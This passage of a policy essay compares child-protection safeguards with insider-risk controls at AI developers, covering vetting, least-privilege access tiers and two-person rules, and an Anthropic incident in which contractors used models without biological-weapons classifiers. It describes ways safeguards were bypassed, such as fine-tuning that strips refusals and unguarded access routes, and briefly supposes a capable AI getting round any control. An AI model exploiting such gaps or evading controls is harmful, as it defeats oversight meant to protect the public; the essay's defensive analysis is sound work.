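An American comparison is harder to interpret. *Child Sexual Abuse and Boundary Violating Behaviors in Youth Serving Organizations* (2024) compared adults aged 18 to 22 with adults aged 32 to 36. Six large organisations, including the Boy Scouts and the YMCA, accounted for 29.1 per cent of the abuse that the younger group had suffered in youth organisations, and 44.5 per cent for the older group. These are shares, not rates, so the figure could have fallen because abuse elsewhere increased, but abuse elsewhere would have had to roughly double to explain the whole change. Some increase is possible, since Safer Society's *How Your Youth Serving Organization Can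 Be an Effective Agent of Prevention* mentions a rising risk of sexual misconduct in American schools. In the National Children's Alliance's *How Are Youth-Serving Organizations Keeping Kids Safe?*, the researcher Luciana Assini-Meytin puts the decline in abuse by adults in the six organisations at 20 per cent.

Even if that decline is real, nobody can say how much any one safeguard contributed to it. The six organisations gave Assini-Meytin's team more than 150 files of codes of conduct, training policies and other documents, so they had many measures in force at once. To isolate the effect of one measure, researchers would have to compare organisations that adopted it with similar organisations that did not. Comparing generations cannot do this because so much else changed in the meantime. It is still reasonable to believe that the safeguards together have reduced abuse somewhat.

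### Why safeguards might work

Fiennes warns that a measure that works in schools may work less well in Scout groups, and an AI company is much less like a school than a Scout group is. Knowing why a measure worked helps in judging whether it will work elsewhere, but few of the studies on the map state the theory behind the measure they tested. The claim that safeguards work through access, visibility and response therefore rests mainly on other research.

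Rayment-McHugh and colleagues cite research on a natural experiment, the COVID-19 lockdowns, which appear to have increased opportunities for abuse within families while making it harder for children to tell anyone and for outsiders to notice. They also cite higher rates of abuse in places where the laws against it are absent, weak or unenforced, though such places differ from others in many ways. The reviews *Context matters* and *Knowledge Development Trajectories of Crime Prevention Domain* both stress the role of bystanders. The second cites a finding that a guardian's presence shortened abuse by 86 per cent. This figure covers only abuse that took place, so it leaves out any that a guardian prevented altogether.

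Other safeguards depend on potential victims recognising and reporting abuse. Fiennes includes studies of a programme called Red Flag, Green Flag People, in which 20 children who took part disclosed abuse, compared with none in the control group. An AI company has no equivalent, because the people its staff might harm are mostly strangers whom it cannot teach to recognise the signs. The safeguards that researchers have tested most are therefore among the least useful to an AI company. Researchers have done very little testing of the ones it could copy most easily, such as rules about access.

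### Means, motive and opportunity

The claim that AI misuse depends on access, visibility and response is partly true by definition, since nobody can misuse a model without access to it or to someone who has it. But it takes evidence to show whether insiders behave differently when others can see what they do. The April 2026 guide by Delaney and colleagues offers a scheme for reasoning about this question but does not test it on real cases. They drew the scheme from forthcoming work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

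They want each developer to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. For insiders, the argument covers three factors:

- Means: whether a person has the ability to cause the harm and conceal it, counting both their own skills and the help a model gives them.
- Motive: whether the person is inclined to cause harm.
- Opportunity: whether the person could get the chance to do it undetected, given the access controls, monitoring and other safeguards in place.

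Harm requires all three, so good evidence that one is missing would be enough in principle. Delaney and colleagues still ask for evidence on each, in case one part of the argument is wrong.

For means, a developer might test whether an internal model helps people with weapons-related tasks more than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. For motive, it would describe its background checks and report how many people its insider-risk process had flagged. For opportunity, it would count the people at each level of access, including those who can use helpful-only models, and explain how it monitors them.

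Opportunity in Delaney and colleagues' scheme largely overlaps with situational prevention. Cohen and Felson's theory also lists three conditions for a crime, so an organisation can work on whichever it can change. Delaney and colleagues look for motive mainly in the person, through vetting and records of past violations. But Wortley argued that a setting can produce a motive, so a developer that followed him would also ask whether its managers ignore small abuses or leave grievances unresolved.

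The idea of means barely applies to child protection, because an adult needs no special skill or equipment to abuse a child. Developers, unlike schools, can take away some of the means by having a model refuse a request, even when the person making it has both a motive and an opportunity.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve. They think arguments about motive will probably matter most in the long run, because a sufficiently capable AI system might get round any control. This reasoning is less convincing for human insiders, because a better model does not make its user's intentions any easier to judge. They also concede that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders. Controls on opportunity are likely to remain the main defence against people, although an insider could use a capable model to look for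 weaknesses in those controls.

The two fields also differ on publicity. Rayment-McHugh and colleagues list the visibility of child safety policies, for example on signs, among the institutional features that affect risk. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use the details as a guide. A developer can reconcile the two by telling all staff the rules while keeping the exact alarm triggers confidential.

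### How misuse of AI differs from child abuse

Safeguards that rely on victims to come forward are less useful against misuse of an AI model than against child abuse, because the victim of a misused model may never find out. Many abused children also tell nobody, which narrows the difference. *The prevalence of child sexual abuse* (2024) links their silence to shame, self-blame, fear and threats, among other causes. Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues, in *Disclosure and non-disclosure of childhood sexual abuse in Australia*, found that younger people were more likely than older ones to have told someone, but that non-disclosure was still widespread. Even so, a victim who speaks after 20 years can expose an offender who is still working with children, whereas misuse of a model may leave nobody able to expose the offender.

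Monitoring could work better in an AI company than it ever has in a school, because a developer can record every request to a model and every answer, while nobody can replay a private conversation between a coach and a child. However, reviewers can't tell from the record why somebody asked a question, and when misuse is rare, most alarms will be false.

Catching someone after a first offence prevents less of the harm in some kinds of AI misuse than in child abuse. The Canadian offenders had hundreds of victims between them, so catching each man after his first offence would have prevented most of the harm. An insider who uses a model to help release a pathogen may only need to do it once, so discovery afterwards is of little use, and the developer has to rely on measures that stop the act or interrupt the preparations. Less extreme misuse is more like child abuse in this respect. An employee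 who tracks a former partner will probably search repeatedly, and a manager who discovers it in the second week can still prevent a good deal of harm.

Motives are also more varied. Delaney and colleagues mention personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for foreign adversaries. Measures that remove excuses will have little effect on people who believe the harm is justified, and a spy may accept a risk of arrest that would deter most employees. Foreign intelligence services can also supply expertise and money. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which Delaney and colleagues quote, acknowledges that defending against "sophisticated insiders" would take more security than the company had yet achieved. The variety of motives weakens deterrence most, while limits on access hold up better because they apply equally to a spy and a curious employee.

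Some insiders may act under pressure from someone else. Delaney and colleagues ask whether developers train staff to recognise coercion and give them a confidential way to report that someone is targeting them. An employee under pressure needs help before they betray the organisation, so a system that treats every sign of trouble as evidence of guilt could make matters worse.

Some of the simplest and clearest rules in child protection forbid a type of behaviour outright. They can work for teachers because very little of what a teacher has to do resembles abuse, although the intimate care of small children can be hard to judge from outside. They are less suited to AI safety testers, who have to make dangerous requests. Rules that allow access only for a particular task and period are more likely to work in both fields.

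Finally, an internal model helps insiders only by what it adds to public models, so restricting it does not prevent misuse that a public model would assist equally well. This limits the safeguard's benefit but also makes it less burdensome, because a developer can reserve its strictest controls for the few models that add the most. Delaney and colleagues think the slow and costly experiments that measure this difference are necessary only after a significant advance in capability. This reasoning would be wrong for a deployer such as a police force, whose staff gain more from the records a model can search than from the model itself.

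### Four transfer conditions

Because these differences don't all support the same conclusion, whether child protection safeguards carry over to AI has to be judged one safeguard at a time. The four transfer conditions below are a test for doing so. They are an inference from the argument and the differences above, not an established standard, and no study has validated them.

1. The harm needs the access that the safeguard governs.
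2. Someone or something can recognise misuse.
3. Whoever notices is independent enough to act.
4. There is time to act before the harm is done.

The condition about access explains why rules for an organisation's own premises would have done little to stop many of the Canadian offenders, who abused children at home. A limit on one internal model at an AI company fails in the same way if a public model would serve the employee's purpose or the employee can reach the internal model through another account.

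Recognising misuse takes subject knowledge as well as access to the records. A security officer with a complete transcript may not know that an answer about cell cultures solves the hardest step in making a virus more dangerous. A virologist or a well-designed classifier might detect this at once, but judging whether it was misuse would still require knowing whether the person asking was a tester on an assignment.

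Independence means that the person who notices a problem has the authority to act and can use it without depending on the suspect. The childcare service in the Doyle case was in a weak position because it was investigating its own employee. An engineer who reviews requests from the executive who sets their pay has a similar problem. Threats to pay or career don't affect a classifier, but someone in the company can switch it off.

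The time available to intervene runs from when misuse becomes recognisable to when nobody can undo the harm. The Canadians who took their positions to reach children waited well over a year, on average, before offending there. An insider who asks a model to break into a hospital's computers might leave only minutes. Someone making a pathogen still has to obtain materials and grow it, which leaves more time, but nobody can take back the knowledge once the model has supplied it.

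Measures that block access in advance must also meet these conditions, but at an earlier stage. The manager who decides whether to grant access must be able to recognise an unjustified request and be free to refuse it. Meeting all four conditions is necessary but does not guarantee that a safeguard will work in a new field, because people may find a way round it or it may never have worked very well in schools.

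The classroom window is a simple example. A developer could do something similar by letting members of a team see one another's requests to a sensitive model. This would cover the relevant access as long as nobody could run the model elsewhere. Colleagues who knew the subject would recognise some kinds of misuse, but they might hesitate to challenge a senior researcher. If they checked the requests only on Fridays, misuse on a Monday could also go unnoticed for four days.

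## Screening people and limiting their access

Even when team members can see one another's requests, somebody still has to decide who joins the team. Screening, or vetting, means looking into a person's past and character to judge whether to trust them. Limiting access means deciding how much any trusted person can do. Organisations often confuse the two by treating a successful check as a reason to grant broad access. A biologist with a clean record and excellent references may well deserve trust, but may not need a model that never refuses, or may no longer need it next month.

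### What record checks catch and miss

Schools in many countries check applicants' criminal records before letting them work with children. A record exists only if somebody reported an offence, the police pursued it and, in most systems, a court convicted the offender. Many abusers never acquire a record, and most of the 23 Canadian offenders had none before their arrests.

Checks can also miss people whom the police already suspect. In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker in the English town of Soham, murdered two ten-year-old girls. The Bichard Inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that in the 1990s police in another part of England had dealt with allegations that he had committed eight sexual offences. None had led to a conviction, and the school did not hear about any of the allegations before it hired him. Parliament responded with a scheme that would have vetted about nine million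 people who worked with children or vulnerable adults. A new government halted it in 2010 as excessive and later cut it back.

Record checks are still worth having because they turn away people with relevant convictions and probably discourage others from applying, although nobody can count those who are deterred. Australia's Royal Commission wanted a stronger national system of checks, but warned in its 2015 report that relying on them too heavily could make organisations complacent and give parents false comfort.

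This is a large part of why safeguarding moved towards limiting opportunity, because a rule against taking children home also applies to people no check has flagged. The Queensland experts ranked situational prevention first but still wanted rigorous reference checks.

Background checks tell AI developers even less than they tell schools. Few people have a criminal record for misusing AI, and no register lists those whom an employer has dismissed for it. A check might still reveal a conviction for stalking or fraud, a false identity or debts that make someone easy to bribe, but it can't reveal a plan that doesn't exist yet. In 2013 the NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, published a study of more than 120 British insider cases. Only 6 per cent of these insiders had joined in order to exploit their access, while 76 per cent had seen the opportunity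 for themselves after joining. The study covers known cases, and a well-trained spy is harder to catch than a resentful clerk, so 6 per cent may be too low. Even if the true figure is several times higher, most insiders would have had no plan to exploit their access when they were hired.

### Testing for dangerous personalities

Some people want to screen for character as well as check records. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic traits could do exceptional damage if they gained influence over a technology as powerful as advanced AI. They propose research into hard-to-fake tests for these traits, which organisations could use when filling the most sensitive positions.

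The argument is strongest for a small number of posts. If ten people can alter a frontier model without anyone else's approval, one sadist among them is a serious problem, and a developer that wrongly rejects a good candidate can usually find another. The British study also provides some evidence that traits matter, since it found that many insiders were manipulative, impulsive or emotionally unstable. But the investigators already knew what these people had done, and the study had no comparison group of loyal employees, some of whom are surely impulsive too.

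One objection is that most existing tests ask people to describe themselves, and a skilled manipulator who wants the job will work out which answers the employer wants. The tests may therefore be least reliable for the people employers most need to detect. Althaus and Baumann recognise this, so they call for new tests instead of recommending the current ones.

Rarity is a harder problem because a better test only partly solves it. In an example from the US National Academies' 2003 review of the polygraph, or lie detector, ten of an organisation's 10,000 employees are spies. If the organisation sets a fairly accurate test to catch eight of them, about 1,600 people fail, or roughly 200 for every spy caught. If it sets the test to reduce false alarms, 39 loyal employees still fail and eight of the ten spies pass. The same arithmetic applies to a personality test, since people who would use a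 model to cause serious harm are presumably rare.

American disability law generally treats a test designed to reveal mental disorders as a medical examination, which an employer may not require before making a job offer. Staff may avoid treatment for depression if they think a diagnosis would make them lose their access. A test could also remove people the organisation needs. A stubborn, suspicious person who irritates managers might score badly, but might also be the one who insists that a safety monitor is broken.

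Personality tests would also be poor at identifying some insiders. An employee whose family has been threatened by a criminal gang may have a normal personality, and so may a committed ideologue. On balance, testing all staff would do more harm than good. For the few posts with the most dangerous access, a developer could instead ask a candidate's former colleagues, including subordinates, how the candidate behaved. Their accounts would at least be based on conduct, and manipulative people have less reason to charm subordinates than managers.

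### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known case of a trusted expert using a dangerous tool against the public, if the FBI identified the right man. That September and October, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

Investigators first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the Justice Department later cleared and whose lawsuit it settled for about $5.8 million. They then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent many years developing anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. Its evidence included a flask of spores in his keeping, RMR-1029, which it identified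 as the parent of the spores in the letters, and the unusual hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

No court tested this evidence. The FBI had asked the National Academies to review the science, and their committee reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. It found the genetic similarities consistent with an origin in the flask, but considered the link weaker than the Justice Department had stated, partly because similar mutations could have arisen separately. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence and on how well investigators ruled out the other people with access to the flask.

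A separate panel of behavioural experts, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, examined Ivins's medical records. It reported that he had long been obsessed with a college sorority, had broken into sorority buildings, and had told a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that the Army could have found enough in these records to deny him access, but that nobody pursued them. Hindsight may have made the warning signs look clearer, because the FBI had already named Ivins as a murderer, but the poisoning plan was alarming even without hindsight.

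The government tightened personnel checks in stages. A 2002 law required the FBI to check everyone with access to certain dangerous germs and toxins against criminal, immigration and other databases. Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after these checks began. He had no disqualifying criminal record, and the troubling information was in his medical history. The Army introduced a reliability programme that included medical information and continued after hiring. In 2012, new federal rules required laboratories handling the most dangerous germs, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before granting access, to keep assessing it afterwards, and to give staff ways to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

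The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, doubted that stricter vetting would help. In 2009 it recommended against extending a full military-style reliability programme to every laboratory, because it found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become dangerous and feared they would drive scientists out of the field.

The case supports access limits even if Ivins was innocent. Whoever sent the anthrax letters needed spores and somewhere to prepare them, and in 2001 a scientist at Fort Detrick could work alone with anthrax at night without first explaining why. A rule requiring that explanation could have been applied without anyone having to judge the scientist's character.

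### Why vetted staff can still be dangerous

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, drew similar conclusions from a wider set of cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known. For example, Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee of a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took it in small amounts over several months, so that each loss looked like normal waste.

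Two of the mistakes that Bunn and Sagan describe in their guide directly concern vetting. Managers assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, and that background checks will solve the problem. Both assumptions lead people to stop looking for insider threats. Bunn and Sagan use Ivins as an example of another mistake, expecting colleagues and supervisors to interpret warning signs correctly. Colleagues who like someone will usually find an innocent explanation for the signs, as they often did for popular teachers who abused children.

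Vetting may also fail even when it is accurate. In 2004 a gang in Belfast took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the officials to help steal £26.5 million from the vault. Bunn and Sagan point out that a perfectly trustworthy employee can become an insider threat when coerced. No background check could have predicted the robbery, but the vault would have been harder to rob if the two local officials had been unable to open it that night.

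Nuclear sites can detect missing uranium by weighing what they have. AI developers can't detect a copied model answer this way, because copying removes nothing. The conclusion about vetting applies more readily to AI developers, since it depends mostly on how managers think about people they trust.

### Least privilege, step by step

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975: give each person only the access their current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. To apply the principle to AI, a developer first has to separate kinds of access by how much harm they allow. The table shows a simple division into four tiers.

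| Tier of access | What the person can do | What can still prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ask questions and give the model tasks | The model's refusals, blocking classifiers and monitoring |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Classifiers, monitoring and checks on the examples |
| Helpful-only model | Make any request without the model refusing | Classifiers, if the developer keeps them on, and monitoring |
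| Model weights | Copy the model and run it elsewhere | Almost nothing, once a copy has left the developer's systems |

Access to fine-tuning should be restricted more tightly than access to chat, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have since added checks, but an employee with direct access to training tools may not have to pass them.

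The developer or deployer also has to decide which model each person may use, and which data and tools that model can reach. The tiers alone are not enough, because chat access to a model connected to police records may allow more harm than access to the weights of a weak model.

In the earlier example, a safety tester's assignment ends on a Friday. The tester normally has chat access to the company's public model. For the assignment, a manager approves access to one helpful-only model, for questions about pathogens, until Friday evening. The classifiers for cyberattacks stay on because the tester doesn't need to break into computers. On Monday the account can no longer reach the helpful-only model, and extending the access requires a new reason. The time limit stops a tester who is now asking out of curiosity and protects one who was never told that the work was over.

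Access has to expire when the assignment it was granted for ends. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its model weights. One requires users of accounts with special cloud privileges to prove their identity again every hour. This helps against someone who has stolen a login, but it doesn't stop a tester who still has access after their assignment ends, because they can prove their identity as often as the system asks.

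Filters should apply to staff unless there is a reason to remove them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system for outside customers. Customers with legitimate scientific work can be exempted from certain classifiers, but monitoring continues and Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on. Before granting an exemption, Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. These checks cover the organisation, so the customer's own vetting of individual scientists still matters. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also lists manual vetting of exempted users among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons.

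A developer has good reason to apply at least this standard to its own workforce. Most engineers never need help with virology, so a classifier that blocks virology will rarely interrupt them. As Anthropic accepts, it will sometimes block harmless requests, and a biologist on the safety team may be interrupted all day. That is a reason to exempt the biologist, but not the whole company.

The last step is to count the people in each tier, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. If 400 people can use a helpful-only model but only 30 are testing it, a manager who sees the count will know that too many people have access before anybody misuses the model. The count has to include contractors and suspended accounts, which are easy to forget because they may not appear on the staff list.

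Least privilege also has drawbacks. Researchers who wait two days for each approval will ask for more access than they need, keep it for longer and perhaps borrow a colleague's account. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that people follow security rules, especially rules that get in the way of their work. A developer should therefore approve routine requests within minutes and reserve slower reviews for the few models that add most to what the public can already do.

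### 50,000 people without the biological filters

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed two failures of access control on the platforms that contractors use to help train its models. In the larger one, mentioned earlier, about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges without the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, over eleven months ending in April 2026.

The Next Web explains that the cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers got no warning. The transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to search them. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, but some only rated a fixed set of answers.

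According to the report, many of the outside vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for people with limited resources who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The company had relied on vendors to decide whom to trust, and had also given the people they chose more access than it intended.

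After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

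This is good evidence that contractors were not openly asking for weapons in large numbers, but weaker evidence about a careful insider. Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have been a good way to get access, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web mentions no similar reading of the 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Dangerous requests are normal in those groups, so reviewers would have needed to compare each request with the person's assignment. The short conversations are also only partly reassuring, because the figures imply an average of about 2,700 exchanges per person, and somebody could have spread a project over many brief chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because some campaigns can be seen only across many requests.

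Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also revised its February assessment, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees that the main worry is possible similar mistakes. He argues that anyone who claims to have defeated the classifiers may well have found a route on which the classifiers weren't running, rather than a way to fool them.

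Counting the people who could use a model without biological filters would probably have exposed this problem much earlier. Anyone checking would have expected a few dozen or a few hundred, and 50,000 would have been hard to explain. Keeping filters on for staff by default might have prevented the problem, because contractors would have had no general internal exemption to inherit.

Other developers may have similar gaps. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI also relies on thousands of contractors, and that several were fired for using AI to do work they were supposed to do themselves. This breach is minor compared with building a weapon, but it shows that contractors do not always use AI as their employer intends. Anthropic says it published its failures partly to prompt other companies to look for the same ones. The Next Web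 found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Contractors who used Mythos Preview

In the smaller failure, a few contractors did break the rules. They worked at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and correct models' answers, and they gained access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the blocking classifiers for biological weapons.

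Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no model weights and did not reach customer data or the company's core networks. This may be the breach the newsletter attacksurfaceai described, since the month, the model and the use of a contractor's access match.

The contractors had weeks with Mythos Preview before the company responded. The response took only ninety minutes, but it started because someone outside the company spoke up, so its speed is the wrong measure of the safeguard. If one of the contractors had wanted help attacking a hospital's computers, two weeks with the model would have been ample.

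According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk of biological misuse low. He agrees, and is more concerned that someone might have used the access for distillation, training another model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation lets an insider pass on some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, so protecting only the weights would not prevent it.

The vendors had vetted these contractors as well, and nothing in the public reports suggests that a criminal record check would have flagged them. Tighter access limits would probably have helped more. If the contractors' accounts and tools had worked only with the models in their assignments, a flaw in one platform would have exposed less, and Mythos Preview might have been out of reach entirely.

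### The insiders developers cannot yet stop

Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders, and this was still true in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the company designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for model weights against cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can yet defend against either group.

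The exclusion predates these reports. A critical online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes an earlier policy that promised controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded insiders who were sophisticated or under a state's influence. The policy also listed "internal employees" among the people it was meant to resist. It therefore covered an ordinary employee who tried to copy the weights, but not one with unusual skill or the backing of a foreign intelligence service.

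These statements concern theft of the weights, so they do not directly show how well Anthropic could stop an insider from misusing a model without stealing it. They are still relevant because such misuse is often easier than theft. An employee may need great skill to get a huge file out of a guarded network, but can ask a model a question just by typing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends a far stricter standard for the industry, under which even malicious employees with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, and for the chance that someone alters a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by strong separation of access,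 controls or monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped to meet a demanding standard while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable concern about pausing development, but a much less convincing reason to delay measures such as expiry dates and head counts, which would hardly slow a company down.

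The insider standard also applies late, only to AI that could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. According to thezvi, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on one internal test of research problems, while the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 per cent. For models that can help people with basic training to make known biological weapons, the policy calls only for a strong argument about theft of weights and about "product surfaces", the services that customers use. Neither a contractor using a feedback platform nor a tester with a helpful-only model fits comfortably into either category.

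That is a serious gap, since a model could help one of a company's researchers grow a virus before it could replace them. Anthropic itself suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding versions of the same measures. Limits on unfiltered biology models would be an obvious place to start.

Stronger technical separation will probably take time. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from mid-May to the end of September to work on more general improvements. It also said it was sceptical that isolated networks, which would cut sensitive systems off from the rest of the company, were feasible within one or two years. For the near future, many people will keep working inside systems from which a skilled insider could take or misuse a great deal.

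### How well screening and access limits transfer

Screening meets the condition about access only if everyone who can reach the model goes through it. Officially, all of the 50,000 contractors did, but the check could not stop even the least sophisticated attackers. The condition about recognising misuse is even harder to meet, because the screener has to recognise someone who may misuse a model years later. A school can at least look for past offences against children, while an AI developer will mostly find nothing on record.

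Vendors that screen the workers they supply have a conflict of interest, because they earn money by supplying people quickly. The developer can reduce this conflict by setting the checks itself and auditing a sample. Screening before hiring can stop an applicant who already intends harm, but it can't detect a grievance or debts that begin years later. Repeating the checks helps only if such changes leave a trace that somebody can find.

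Access limits work better than screening, especially because they can block a request before the model answers it. But the Mythos Preview incident shows how easily people can bypass them through an unguarded route. Developers should therefore test for routes that a contractor or junior employee could use, as well as those open to an outside hacker.

Somebody must also be able to recognise an unjustified request for access. This is easier than judging a person's character or the meaning of a transcript. A manager can usually tell whether an engineer who maintains the billing system needs a helpful-only biology model. Requests from the safety team are harder to judge, because the approver needs to understand both the science and the requester's assignment.

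The approver also has to be free to say no. A team leader under pressure to finish an evaluation may approve everything the team asks for, and a junior administrator may feel unable to refuse a famous researcher. For the most dangerous tiers of access, approval should come from someone outside the project whose pay and promotion do not depend on it, and preferably from more than one such person.

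## Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires at least two people to do, watch or approve a sensitive act. For example, a second person might have to approve access to a dangerous model. Nuclear forces, banks and youth clubs all have two-person rules, but the second person does a different job in each.

### Watching, acting together and approving

Child protection mostly relies on having two people present. A sports club may forbid coaches to be alone with a child, so another adult stays within sight during training. The second adult would probably see any abuse and could step in, though the rule doesn't make abuse physically impossible. The rule also removes the privacy that abusers usually need.

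Some tasks need two people to act. In the control centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. One officer therefore cannot launch alone, even if the other does not notice anything wrong.

Nuclear forces also require more than one person to be present for some tasks, such as maintaining a weapon. The American rule requires at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step, so someone who doesn't understand the work doesn't count. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004).

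When a bank clerk enters a large payment, a colleague usually has to approve it before the money leaves. Software companies use code review similarly, with a colleague reading a programmer's proposed change before it goes live. Approval prevents a bad act only if the system blocks the act until the approval arrives. If programmers can make a change first and have it reviewed later, the review only makes the change visible. An approver also sees only part of what happens. A manager who grants someone two hours of access to a server has accepted a reason for the access but doesn't see what the person does there.

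All of these rules fail if both people take part willingly or, like the two officials in the Northern Bank robbery, under duress.

### Two adults with children

Scouting America, formerly the Boy Scouts of America, requires at least two registered adult leaders aged 21 or over at every activity and meeting, a rule it calls "two-deep leadership". Two leaders at a camp could still each go off with a different child, so the organisation also bans one-to-one contact between adults and young people, inside and outside Scouting. The ban covers phone calls, text messages and social media, so a leader who writes to a Scout has to include another adult.

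Childcare centres find such a rule harder to follow because they open for long hours and staff have to change nappies and watch sleeping children. In August 2025, as The Nightly's *Childcare educator register, mandatory training among new Government strategies* reported, Australia's national regulator was to consider a "four eyes" rule, which would require at least two adults to be with children at all times. The Australian Department of Education's *A year of action to strengthen child safety* reports that in February 2026 ministers accepted an assessment of supervision and other safeguarding practices.

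The Queensland Government's *Child safety reform July update* (2026) explains that centres will need a written risk assessment and a plan for any situation in which one educator supervises children alone. Ministers agreed to this on 15 July 2026 instead of a four-eyes rule for every centre, and governments expect to change the law in 2027. Managers will at least have to think about when staff work alone, and inspectors will have something to check, but the reform doesn't require a second adult to be present.

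The ministers also agreed to limit the use of staffing ratios "across the service", which count all the adults and children in a centre together. If the rules require one adult for every five children, a centre with two rooms of ten children needs four adults. The centre still meets the ratio if three of them work in one room and the fourth is alone with ten children in the other. The Y NSW, which welcomed the regulator's assessment, said that unclear rules had allowed "technically compliant approaches" that may not always be safe.

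Staff shortages make this more likely. One expert interviewed by Harris and colleagues said that centres trying to save money do not pay overtime or replace absent staff, so "important checks and balances" lapse. In the Parliament of Australia's *Quality and safety of Australia's early childhood education and care system*, a Senate committee was concerned about pressures that reduce the number of educators while children sleep or rest. In *Urgent reform crucial to solving serious safety issues in early childhood settings* (2026), the Independent Education Union of Australia NSW/ACT Branch criticises waivers that temporarily exempt some centres in New South Wales from staffing requirements. The union has an interest in more hiring, but centres do need enough staff to follow a two-adult rule.

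No trial appears to have tested the two-adult rule on its own. The Boy Scouts were among the six American organisations in which abuse seems to have declined, but they also had many other safeguards. The Canadian offenders and the Queensland experts disagreed about the rule, though the experts may have objected to the words "no exceptions" more than to requiring a second adult.

Hospitals provide better evidence on how well a second person checks. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital, which required two nurses to check many of the drugs. The nurses nearly always did so, but the second nurse checked independently in only about 1 per cent of these cases. Usually the first nurse had already told the second what to expect, and checks done this way prevented no more errors than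 a single nurse's check. The study examined mistakes rather than abuse, but a colleague's word could also weaken a check on that colleague's conduct.

People also make exceptions for those they trust. A coach whom every family has known for years may be allowed to drive a child home because no other adult is free. Bunn and Sagan warn nuclear security managers about the same halo effect. An offender can also go where the rule does not apply, as most of the Canadian offenders did.

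### How often a second person stops a bad act

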